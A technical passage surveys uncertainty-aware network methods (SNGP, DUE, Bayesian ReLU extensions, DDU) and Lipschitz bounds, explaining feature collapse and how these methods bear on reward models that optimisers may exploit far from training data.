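The method in both papers is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It constrains the layers of a feature extractor h to roughly preserve distances, and replaces the output layer with an approximate GP on the features h(x). An exact GP is impractical because inverting K takes about N³ operations, and because the posterior formulas do not hold exactly for class labels, which are not Gaussian.

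To avoid the large matrix, SNGP uses random Fourier features. It passes h(x) through D cosines,

φ_j(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(w_jᵀh(x) + b_j),

where the entries of w_j come from a standard normal distribution and b_j is uniform between 0 and 2π. These numbers stay fixed throughout training. Now multiply the features of two inputs and use the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The random shift b_j cancels in A − B, but in A + B it makes the cosine average to zero. The average of cos(wᵀ(h − h')) over normally distributed w is exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2), the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x') therefore approximates the kernel, with an error of order σ²/√D.

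The output is now g(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ, a linear function of D trainable weights. A Gaussian prior on β amounts to a penalty on ‖β‖² in the training loss, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole network. For the variance, SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior over β as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights β̂. The curvature of the loss at β̂ gives the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix. With two classes and a unit prior it is

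Σ̂⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p̂_i (1 − p̂_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where φ_i is the feature vector of training example i and p̂_i is the predicted probability. Examples near 50% add the most. In regression with unit noise, every example counts fully. One pass through the data builds this matrix, and its size depends on D, usually 1,024, rather than on N. The variance at a new input is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣ̂φ(x).

SNGP then uses the variance to temper its prediction:

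p(y | x) = softmax( φ(x)ᵀβ̂ / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)) ).

With two classes, an output of 4 means a confidence of 98% if the variance is zero, but only 79% if it is 20. Uncertainty pulls the tempered output towards zero whether it is positive or negative. This would be awkward if the output were used to score outcomes, because an outcome with a negative predicted reward would score higher if it were unfamiliar.

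The layer also omits some sources of uncertainty. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, point out that SNGP treats the weights of the feature extractor as known. It also doesn't model label noise that varies from input to input, as when annotators confuse similar dog breeds. Their extension adds a second source of variance for that noise. A reward model should also keep label noise separate from uncertainty due to limited data, since collecting more data can reduce the latter but won't resolve disagreement among human judges.

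### What SNGP detects

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ordinary network, with networks that had only one of its two changes, and with ensembles of ordinary networks. In the image tests, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and measured how well they identified SVHN house numbers as unfamiliar. In the CLINC language test, they trained BERT to sort chatbot requests into 150 services, then gave it requests that belonged to none of them. In a genomics test, they trained a network on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria, then gave it DNA from 60 classes that biologists had discovered later. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

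| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | Chatbot requests | Bacterial DNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| GP layer only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 | 0.672 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.671 |

On photographs, almost all the improvement comes from the GP layer. On chatbot requests, each change helps on its own, and the two together help more. The bacterial result is weak in absolute terms. With an AUROC of 0.672, the network ranks a familiar sequence above an unfamiliar one only about two times in three. The gain also shrinks when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested with CIFAR-100 photographs as the unfamiliar inputs, SNGP scored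 0.902, the ordinary network 0.893 and the ensemble 0.914.

Softmax divides by the outputs' total, which discards their overall size and with it part of the signal. Liu and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score that keeps this information, K/(K + Σ_k e^(g_k)), where K is the number of classes and g_k is the output for class k. With this score, SNGP reached 0.982 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 0.954 for the ordinary network.

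SNGP is almost as accurate as an ordinary network. It classified 95.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for the ordinary network, and 76.1% against 76.2% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Its calibration error was 3.0% on CIFAR-100, against 10.7% for the ordinary network, and 6.0% against 25.8% on deliberately corrupted versions of the same images. In Liu and colleagues' 2020 timings, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network took 3.9 and an ensemble of ten took 38.

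### More data, less doubt everywhere

Random features have a drawback that does not show up in benchmarks of this size. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained SNGP on points from two clusters on a line, with a gap between them. With 1,000 training points, its uncertainty in the gap was high. With a million points from the same clusters, and still none in the gap, its uncertainty there was as low as inside the clusters.

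The precision matrix shows why. The model has only D weights, and each example makes it surer of some combination of them. Once the data have settled all D weights, no uncertainty remains for any input. To put a number on this, set σ = 1 and consider inputs far from the data. As h(x) ranges over a large region, the D cosines oscillate at unrelated rates, so the average of φφᵀ over the region is I/D. The average variance there is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ̂, divided by D. For regression with unit noise this equals

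(1/D) Σ_j 1 / (1 + N c_j),

where the c_j are the eigenvalues of the average of φ_iφ_iᵀ over the training examples. Each term is the fraction of prior uncertainty left in one direction of weight space, and any direction that the data touch at all goes to zero as N grows.

The decline is fastest if the data spread evenly over all directions, which makes every c_j about 1/D. With D = 1,024, the far-away variance is then 0.51 after 1,000 examples and 0.001 after a million. It falls more slowly in actual networks because real features are spread much less evenly and, in classification, the factor p̂(1 − p̂) gives little weight to examples whose predicted probability is already near 0 or 1. An exact GP keeps its full prior variance far from the data, however many examples there are, because k_* goes to zero there.

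Van Amersfoort and colleagues propose an alternative called deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). It also constrains its feature extractor, but it keeps the true RBF kernel and instead summarises the data. It does this with m inducing points, which are invented inputs in feature space, and a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those points. Training adjusts both so that this small GP matches the GP on all the data as closely as possible. The matrix computations then take on the order of m²N operations instead of N³. The approximation can be exact when there are as many inducing points as training examples, whereas random features become exact only when D is infinite.

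Very few inducing points can be enough, because a trained feature extractor groups similar examples into clusters. DUE initially places its inducing points at the cluster centres. On CIFAR-10 it needed only ten, and the network was 3% slower than one with a softmax output. It classified 95.6% of test images correctly and had an AUROC of 0.958 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, about the same as SNGP. In the experiment with the gap, its uncertainty looked similar with 1,000 training points and with a million. Unlike DUQ, DUE also handles regression. On a benchmark for predicting the effects of medical treatments and referring uncertain cases to an expert, it beat every alternative that van Amersfoort and colleagues tried.

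A GP with inducing points can also fail to revert to its default. In a similar one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues fitted a standard inducing-point GP with a prior mean of zero, and its mean settled below zero in the gap and beyond both ends of the data. They add that newer versions may not have this problem. The mean probably missed zero because such a model reverts with distance from its inducing points. If training leaves an inducing point outside the data or produces a long length scale, the model reverts much further out.

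### A default with ripples

The random cosines affect the mean as well as the variance. An RBF fades to zero with distance, but a cosine never does, so a finite sum of cosines cannot settle at a default either. Set σ = 1 again, and write the output as

g(x) = √(2/D) Σ_j β_j cos(w_jᵀh(x) + b_j).

Far from the data, the phases inside the cosines behave like independent random angles. The cosine of a random angle has mean 0 and variance 1/2, so the variance of the output across distant inputs is (2/D) · Σ_j β_j² · (1/2) = ‖β‖²/D. The output is centred on the default but ripples around it with a standard deviation of ‖β‖/√D. (For a kernel of amplitude σ, multiply by σ.)

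Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's mean tends to zero far from the data, but their proof uses the exact RBF kernel instead of the random Fourier features that approximate it in SNGP. Their plot of a one-dimensional fit shows ripples, which they attribute to the Fourier features.

The effect of the ripples depends on ‖β‖. For the two examples at x = 0 and x = 1, the smallest weights that fit have a norm of about 1.08, so with 1,024 cosines the ripple has a standard deviation of 0.034. The highest output among a million random distant inputs would be roughly five standard deviations above the default, at about 0.16, well below the peak of 1.02 near the data.

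Suppose there are 100 examples with label 1, so far apart in feature space that the kernel treats them as unrelated. Each adds about 1 to ‖β‖², so the norm is about 10 and the ripple has a standard deviation of 0.31. The highest score among a million distant inputs would then be about 1.5, well above every label. A trained feature extractor reduces the problem by clustering, since many examples with nearly the same features and the same label together need little more weight than one example. The number to compare with D is therefore closer to the number of clusters than to the number of examples. Adding cosines also helps, but the ripple shrinks only as 1/√D, so halving it takes four times as many.

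The layer's output cannot exceed √(2/D) Σ_j |β_j|, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √2‖β‖, whereas a linear function has no such limit. But the output approaches this bound repeatedly far from the data. By a theorem of Kronecker, the phases along almost any ray in feature space eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of angles, including the one that makes every term positive. The bound is about 1.3 for the two examples, so strictly speaking their highest scores also lie far from the data. With 1,024 phases to align, however, those scores are so far away that no search along a ray would reach them. Gradient ascent through many feature dimensions can align phases much more efficiently than random sampling does, so five standard deviations is not a safe limit on what an optimiser could find, although the optimiser can only reach features that some input produces.

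### Bayesian versions of ReLU networks

A less invasive approach keeps the ReLU network and adds uncertainty about its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a trained two-class network, for instance with the Laplace approximation. They temper the output as SNGP does, dividing it by √(1 + (π/8)v(x)). The divisor is always positive, so the output keeps its sign and the predicted class stays the same.

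Far along a ray, a ReLU network is linear, so its output grows in proportion to the distance t. Its sensitivity to each weight grows at most in proportion to t as well, which gives a variance of order t² and a standard deviation of order t. In the ratio, the two growth rates cancel. Confidence levels off at a constant below 1, whereas Hein and colleagues had shown that it tends to 1 in an ordinary ReLU network. A distribution over the last layer alone is enough. If its weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the far-away confidence is at most

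s( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) ),

where s is the logistic function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

The constant can still be high. If a two-class network has output f(x) = x and the slope has a standard deviation of 0.5, its confidence tends to 96% as x grows. With a standard deviation of 1, it tends to 83%. A wider prior on the weights lowers the limit further, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on the training data, where high confidence is justified.

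Complete uncertainty at infinity requires a variance that grows faster than t². Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the shortfall to the finite number of ReLUs. Beyond the last crease nothing new can happen to the function, so all the uncertainty comes from slopes that are already in place. They therefore add infinitely many further ReLUs, with creases spread evenly along the axis and random weights of mean zero. A ReLU with its crease at c contributes (x − c)² to the variance once x has passed c. Adding up the contributions from 0 to x gives

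σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3,

where σ² now sets the size of the random weights. The same construction covers negative x, and with several inputs the method averages over the coordinates. The output grows like t and the standard deviation like t^(3/2), so the tempered output shrinks like 1/√t and all classes become equally likely in the limit.

This infinite collection of ReLUs is a GP with almost no variance near the origin. If the training data are centred and scaled to lie there, adding the GP to a trained Bayesian network requires no retraining and barely changes predictions near the data. But the extra variance depends on distance from the origin, not from the nearest training example, so a gap in the middle of the data gets very little of it. Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the construction to the network's hidden features, which lets the added uncertainty adapt better to the data.

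Neither version changes the mean. If f(x) = x is a reward, an optimiser that maximises only the mean will still go to the edge of the search space. The added variance can help only if the optimiser uses it, for example by maximising a lower confidence bound, the mean minus κ standard deviations. In the simple version, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the slope, the bound is x(1 − 0.5κ), a straight line that rises unless κ is at least 2. With the cubic variance, the bound eventually falls for any positive κ. If we ignore the smaller quadratic term, the bound peaks at x = 4/(3κ²σ²), which is about 1.3 when κσ = 1 but 133 when κσ = 0.1. The two labels do not determine σ, so whether the peak is near them depends on the σ the modeller chooses.

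## Preserving distance inside the network

A Gaussian-process output layer measures distance between feature vectors, not between inputs, so it fails under feature collapse, as DUQ does. If the feature extractor maps a meaningless image onto the features of a training photograph, the GP gives both images the same mean and the same small variance.

In their paper on DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the effect in two dimensions. They trained an extractor to separate two round clusters of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The extractor squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of one of the clusters.

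### Why training discards differences

The simplest cause is that some input dimensions don't help predict the label. In DUQ's example, the label depends only on the sign of x_1, so a feature extractor can drop x_2 without losing accuracy. If it does, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have identical features, and any output layer gives them the same output.

Classifiers also distort the differences they keep. Liu and colleagues point out that a network lowers its training loss by making its outputs on the training examples large. It can do this by stretching feature space along the few directions that separate the classes, which makes differences in other directions relatively smaller without reducing accuracy on familiar inputs.

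In deep kernel learning, which trains a feature extractor and a GP together, the training objective itself rewards collapse. The objective is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training labels. Write the covariance matrix of the N labels as s(K + τI), where K holds the kernel values between training features, s is an overall scale and τ is the noise relative to that scale. With a prior mean of zero,

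log p(y) = −½ log|s(K + τI)| − yᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹y / (2s) + constant.

Training also chooses s. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that, at the best s, the second term equals −N/2 whatever the features are. The features then affect the likelihood only through the determinant term, which improves as the determinant shrinks. If two examples have identical features, K has two identical rows and its determinant is zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that the likelihood has no upper limit if the extractor can move examples arbitrarily close together and the noise can shrink to zero.

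A case with two examples shows which ones the objective merges. Let k be the kernel value between their features, and let the noise be zero. With the best s, the log likelihood is, up to a constant,

½ log((1 + k) / (1 − k))

if both labels are 1, and minus this if the labels are 1 and −1. For equal labels it is 1.5 at k = 0.9 and 2.6 at k = 0.99, and it grows without limit as the two sets of features merge. For opposite labels it falls without limit, so training pushes those examples apart.

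A network's limited flexibility keeps the likelihood finite in practice, but the pressure toward collapse remains, and it also applies to GPs with inducing points. The determinant involves only training examples, so the proof does not show directly that unfamiliar inputs collapse too. The likely explanation is that an extractor merges varied photographs of dogs by ignoring whatever varies among them, and an unfamiliar image may differ from those dogs only in ways the extractor ignores.

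### Limits on stretching and shrinking

To prevent collapse, researchers try to make the extractor h bi-Lipschitz. This means that there are constants 0 < L_1 ≤ L_2 such that, for every pair of inputs,

L_1 d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_2 d(x, x′),

where d is a distance between inputs. The upper bound keeps small changes from moving the features far, which helps the network generalise. Only the lower bound prevents collapse.

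If the nearest training input is at distance r from a test input, every training example's features are at least L_1 r from the test input's features, so under an RBF kernel of length scale ℓ the kernel values are at most σ² exp(−L_1² r² / (2ℓ²)). The model therefore reverts at least as fast as a GP on the raw inputs with length scale ℓ/L_1. If L_1 is tiny, this length scale is large, and the model may revert only extremely far from the training data.

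DUQ encourages this condition with a two-sided gradient penalty, which is a soft constraint and applies only at the inputs where training evaluates it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalising the gradients of the features, which seems closer to the goal. Because this requires hundreds of gradients for each input, they estimated the penalty from random combinations of the features. This worked on the two moons dataset but not on larger ones. Liu and colleagues later paired DUQ's penalty with a GP output layer. With this pairing, networks trained on CIFAR-100 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.835 for the same output layer with no constraint on the extractor.

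Reversible networks take a stricter approach, using layers whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs, so two different inputs never have exactly the same features. Reversibility alone is not enough to preserve distance, because a function like x³ is reversible yet maps 0 and 0.01 to values only a millionth apart. With suitable limits on each layer, a reversible network can satisfy both bounds, but it has to carry every input dimension through to the last layer, which takes a lot of memory. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built a reversible version of DUQ that did well on the two moons dataset. On larger datasets they could not get good accuracy and uncertainty, and they concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important reason image networks work.

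SNGP and DUE use spectral normalisation with residual connections, which takes less computation than either alternative. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. At each training step, the method estimates this value by power iteration, multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose to turn it towards the direction of greatest stretch. If the estimate λ exceeds a chosen bound c, the method replaces the matrix W with cW/λ. A ReLU never increases distances, so limiting how much the matrices stretch vectors also limits how much the layers built from them stretch distances.

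Spectral normalisation gives only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from the residual connection, which adds a block's input x to its output, so the block computes x + g(x).

### The residual-block proposition

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖.

The change in g can cancel part of the change in x, but not all of it. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of (1 + α)‖x − x′‖. For n such blocks in a row the factors multiply, which gives the proposition that Liu and colleagues use to justify SNGP:

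(1 − α)^n ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^n ‖x − x′‖.

It requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input.

For α = 0.9 and ten blocks, the lower factor is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ and the upper factor is 1.9¹⁰, about 613. Under this guarantee, inputs a billion units apart can still end up as close neighbours for a GP with a length scale of 1. If all distances shrank equally, a shorter length scale could compensate, and DUE does set its initial length scale from the average distance between training features. The problem arises when some directions shrink relative to others. If every g multiplies one coordinate by −0.9 and another by 0.9, the network reaches both extremes, and their ratio is about 6 × 10¹².

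Nothing in training particularly favours this worst case, so a real network may preserve distance far better than the proposition guarantees. A smaller α would strengthen the guarantee. With α = 0.1, ten blocks can shrink a distance to no less than 0.35 times its original size and stretch it to no more than 2.6 times. But each block can then barely change its input, and Liu and colleagues warn that such strict limits push the network towards the identity map and reduce its accuracy.

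The published image models used bounds above 1. SNGP's Wide ResNet, a standard residual network for photographs, used c = 6, and DUE's used 3 on CIFAR-10. Both teams looked for the smallest value that preserved accuracy. The proposition covers neither network, because it gives no positive lower bound once α reaches 1. For example, a block with g(x) = −x has α = 1 and maps every input to zero. Each residual branch in these networks also contains two convolutions, so a bound of 6 on each allows the branch to stretch distances by a factor of up to 36.

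Some smaller models use a bound below 1. DUE's networks for one- and two-dimensional examples had four layers and a bound of 0.95, which gives a lower factor of 0.05⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues recommend values between 0.95 and 1 for the dense layers of transformers. But attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so limiting the weight matrices does not by itself limit the whole branch.

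Batch normalisation loosens the bounds further. It divides each channel of the features by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale γ_i, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ_i| to standard deviation across the channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these ratios in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation and found values up to about 12, with 95% of the channels above 1. SNGP applies spectral normalisation only to the convolutions, so its nominal bound of 6 omits this factor. DUE applies it to the batch-normalisation layers too, but the method for larger convolutions underestimates the spectral norm, so the actual stretch can still exceed the chosen bound.

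### Detection with and without the constraint

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether constraining the extractor helps. They trained two deep-kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each one's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. SV-DKL places its inducing points on a grid, while GPDNN lets them move freely. GPDNN with the constraint is essentially DUE. The table gives the AUROC.

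| Method | VGG-19, unconstrained | Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL's uncertainty estimates were no better than guessing, although the network still classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has avoided collapse.

However, the two columns differ in backbone as well as in spectral normalisation, because VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, kept the Wide ResNet and varied only the spectral bound. The middle columns again give AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

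| Spectral bound | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.869 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.897 | 95.8% |
| 6 | 0.930 | 0.892 | 95.5% |
| None | 0.956 | 0.902 | 95.5% |

The network with no spectral normalisation had the highest score in both tests. The differences on house numbers were about as large as the variation between runs, but on CIFAR-100 images the network with the strictest bound scored clearly lower than the one with no bound. This agrees with the SNGP results on photographs, where nearly all the improvement came from the GP layer. Most of the gain in DUE's experiment therefore probably came from replacing VGG-19 with a residual network.

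Spectral normalisation does help elsewhere, as SNGP's results on chatbot requests showed. Liu and colleagues also trained a network of 12 residual layers on two narrow clusters of points in a plane. With only a GP output layer, the network's uncertainty depended heavily on distance from the boundary between the classes. Adding spectral normalisation made its uncertainty resemble that of an exact GP on the raw inputs. However, that network expands two input dimensions into 128, whereas image networks reduce the number of dimensions.

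### Fewer features than inputs

DUE's extractor turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that a map that reduces dimension in this way cannot be bi-Lipschitz over the whole input space, whatever its spectral bound. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never gives two inputs the same output, which is impossible when the output space has lower dimension, by a theorem Brouwer published in 1911.

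They also describe how to find two distant inputs with nearly the same features. Near any image, a smooth extractor is approximately linear, with a 640-by-3,072 matrix of slopes, so at least 2,432 independent directions leave the features unchanged to first order. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features by order ε². After C/ε such steps, each in a newly chosen direction of this kind that doesn't undo the earlier steps, the image has moved a distance of order C, while its features have changed by only order Cε. Smaller steps make the change in features as small as desired.

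The theorem concerns the whole input space, but realistic images occupy a much thinner region of it. Liu and colleagues note that a map can approximately preserve distances even when it greatly reduces the dimension. So an extractor could keep all realistic images apart and still give unrealistic images the same features as realistic ones. Such an extractor is good enough for comparing realistic images, but an optimiser may produce unrealistic ones.

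Smith and colleagues looked at spatial frequencies to explain why image networks nonetheless detect unfamiliar photographs well. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine texture. Most image networks shrink their feature maps. In effect, they apply an operation at full size and then keep every second pixel in each direction. This turns a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel into a uniform patch, but it preserves a broad shadow. Distances between images can therefore survive the shrinking if the images differ at low frequencies and the residual blocks preserve those differences.

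Residual blocks provably preserve the low-frequency difference between two images under two conditions. Each residual branch must have a Lipschitz constant L below 1, and low frequencies must dominate the difference whenever it reaches a ReLU. Convolutions rescale each frequency separately. A ReLU mixes frequencies, but it cannot concentrate more of the difference in a band that already dominates. The branch therefore scales the low-frequency difference by at most L. Because the block adds the branch's output to its input, the triangle inequality guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − L of that difference remains.

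On FashionMNIST, low frequencies dominated for 86% of the inputs but for only about half or fewer of the intermediate feature maps. The theorem's conclusion held in more cases than its conditions did. With bounds below 1, the researchers found no violations of the conclusion on any of their image datasets. On CIFAR-10, they found none even in networks without spectral normalisation. Networks with loose bounds often violated the conclusion early in training and then mostly stopped, which the researchers could not explain.

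Smith and colleagues got a different result when they searched deliberately. They started from a real image and took random steps, removing the part of each step that would change the distance to the original features. In CIFAR-10 networks with a bound of 0.9, this moved the image by 4.47 on average and its features by only 0.89. When they restricted the search to low frequencies, the image moved just as far and its features moved by 0.63. The theorem still holds because low frequencies stop dominating inside the network for the images the search found. Filtering out high frequencies after every block prevented low-frequency collapse, but it greatly reduced accuracy and did not prevent high-frequency collapse.

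### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Even a network that preserved distance perfectly would preserve the wrong distance if d measured differences in pixels or words. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many of its pixel values but hardly affects what it shows. Adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but can reverse the meaning.

For a given pair of inputs, let d_S be the surface distance, d_X the distance in meaning, and ρ = d_X/d_S. If the network is bi-Lipschitz in surface distance, then

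(L_1/ρ) d_X ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (L_2/ρ) d_X.

Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind and describe it as a basic guarantee. The guarantee is weak wherever ρ is large. If adding "not" to a sentence makes ρ = 100 for the pair, the lower constant falls a hundredfold. The upper constant also falls, which can be worse because a strict L_2 then forces the network to give the sentence and its negation similar features. A reward model that scores written answers needs to tell them apart.

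Pairs with a small ρ have the opposite problem. The lower bound makes the features respond to meaningless changes, such as static in a photograph or the temperature on a distant planet. A model that preserved all these differences would treat most new inputs as unfamiliar, including good ones.

Spectral normalisation limits distortion equally in all directions, but data augmentation can teach a network which differences matter. A developer alters training images in ways that keep their meaning, for example by rotating them slightly, and trains the network to give the altered images the same labels. When Liu and colleagues added a standard augmentation method to a network with a GP output layer, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.964 to 0.978. Adding spectral normalisation brought no further gain (0.976). With CIFAR-100 as the training set, augmentation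 raised the score from 0.835 to 0.855, and spectral normalisation raised it further to 0.870. Augmentation shapes distances only near the training examples, and it requires someone to know which changes are harmless, which people know far better for photographs than for DNA sequences.

### Fitting a density to the features

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) replaces the GP with a simpler test of whether features are familiar. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, train an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then compute the mean m_y and covariance matrix C_y of the training features z in each class y. These define a mixture of Gaussians,

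q(z) = Σ_y q(y) N(z; m_y, C_y),

where q(y) is the share of class y. A low density q(z) marks an input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output measures how ambiguous the input is among the known classes. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar data, and it performed on a par with deep ensembles.

The covariance matrices account for how much each feature varies within a class, which removes one weakness of a fixed RBF kernel. If a feature has a standard deviation of only 0.01 among a class's training examples, a deviation of 0.1 is ten standard deviations and the density falls sharply, whereas an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 would barely change. DDU can therefore detect differences that the extractor has shrunk, but not ones it has erased, because inputs with identical features have identical densities.

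Estimating the covariance matrices takes a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to determine a full covariance matrix for 640 features without an extra assumption. Liu and colleagues consider DDU and DUE to need too many computing resources for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet.

*probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes DDU and still describes its feature map as approximately bi-Lipschitz because of spectral normalisation and residual connections. Smith and colleagues' theorem rules this out over the whole input space if the network reduces the number of dimensions. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats feature collapse as a continuing obstacle to estimating uncertainty in one pass, and distinguishes the final features from the representations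 at earlier layers. An earlier layer may still contain a difference between inputs that later layers discard.

DDU leaves the network's prediction unchanged. Unfamiliar features only lower a separate density score, whereas with a GP output layer they pull the prediction back to the prior mean. A reward model with an ordinary linear output and a DDU detector would still give high scores to some unfamiliar inputs, and the detector would help only if the optimiser used the density score.

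## Lipschitz limits on the reward itself

Spectral normalisation in SNGP and DUE limits how far the feature extractor stretches distances. A developer can instead limit the whole reward function f, from the raw input to the final score. Its Lipschitz constant is at most K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs. If the model matches the label y_i at a training input x_i, then f(x) ≤ y_i + K d(x, x_i). The score therefore cannot exceed the nearest example's label plus K times the distance to it.

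A Lipschitz limit slows the reward's growth but does not make it revert to a default. In the example with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1, fitting both labels requires K to be at least 1, and K = 1 allows the straight line f(x) = x, which predicts 10 at x = 10. The limit also does little to restrict small slopes on irrelevant inputs. Adding the 1,000 slopes of 0.01 that together let an optimiser gain 10 raises the constant only from 1 to √(1 + 1000 × 0.01²), about 1.05.

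The limit does rule out sudden jumps, since an input within 0.1 of a training example can score at most 0.1K above its label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how classifiers use the same inequality to certify that no small change to an input alters the predicted class. It stresses that such a certificate shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at one input stays wrong in a neighbourhood around it. For rewards, suppose that f and the true reward both have K = 1 and that f overrates some input by 5. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2 per unit of distance, so f overrates everything within 2.5 of that input.

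### The lowest function that fits

Many functions with the same K can fit the same labels. The lowest of them is

f_low(x) = max_i (y_i − K d(x, x_i)).

Each training example defines a downward-opening cone with its tip at the label and sides of slope K. At every input, f_low equals the height of the highest cone.

The labels are consistent with K if |y_i − y_j| ≤ K d(x_i, x_j) for every pair. In that case f_low(x) = max_i (y_i − K d(x, x_i)) fits every label, because no other term exceeds y_j at x_j. Each term has Lipschitz constant K by the triangle inequality, and taking the maximum preserves this. Any other function f that fits the labels with the same constant satisfies f(x) ≥ y_i − K d(x, x_i) for every i, so f_low is the lowest such function. The highest is f_high(x) = min_i (y_i + K d(x, x_i)). These are the two extremes of the McShane–Whitney extension theorem, which *Lipschitz Extensions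 and Approximations* (2020) generalises.

The global maximum of f_low is at the training input with the highest label, however large the search space. Call that input x_m and its label y_m. Distances are never negative, so every cone satisfies y_i − K d(x, x_i) ≤ y_i ≤ y_m, and f_low cannot exceed y_m anywhere. At x_m it equals y_m. If K is positive, any other input where f_low equals y_m must be at distance zero from an example with that same label. This argument doesn't use consistency, which is needed only for f_low to match the other labels and to bound the true reward from below.

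With K = 1, f_low in the running example follows the line up to x = 1, then falls as 2 − x, reaching −8 at x = 10, where f_high is 10. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the two functions, which is 18 at x = 10, to measure how strongly the data constrain a prediction. The average of f_low and f_high also fits the labels with K = 1, but it equals 1 for every x from 1 upwards, the same plateau as in a normalised RBF layer. A weighted average that favours f_high rises without limit as x increases.

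Because of this guarantee, a protein designer who maximised f_low over all sequences would get back the best sequence already measured. The function is therefore useful only for ranking a set of choices that excludes the training examples.

### Ranking actions from old records

In batch reinforcement learning, for example, an agent chooses actions using only a fixed set of recorded steps, and from a new state it cannot simply return to the best state on record. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic and that its rewards and state transitions have known Lipschitz constants, L_ρ and L_f. They look for the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return over all environments that agree with the records.

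For the first action, this worst case equals the lower extension, which is the maximum, over records of that action, of the recorded reward minus L_ρ times the distance to the recorded state. After that action, the agent's state is uncertain too. Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) prove in *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* that the exact problem is NP-hard even with two steps, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

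The practical algorithm, CGRL, settles for a looser lower bound. It chains recorded steps together even when one step ends somewhere other than where the next begins, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to each jump. With N steps remaining, the penalty per unit of distance is

L_ρ (1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1)).

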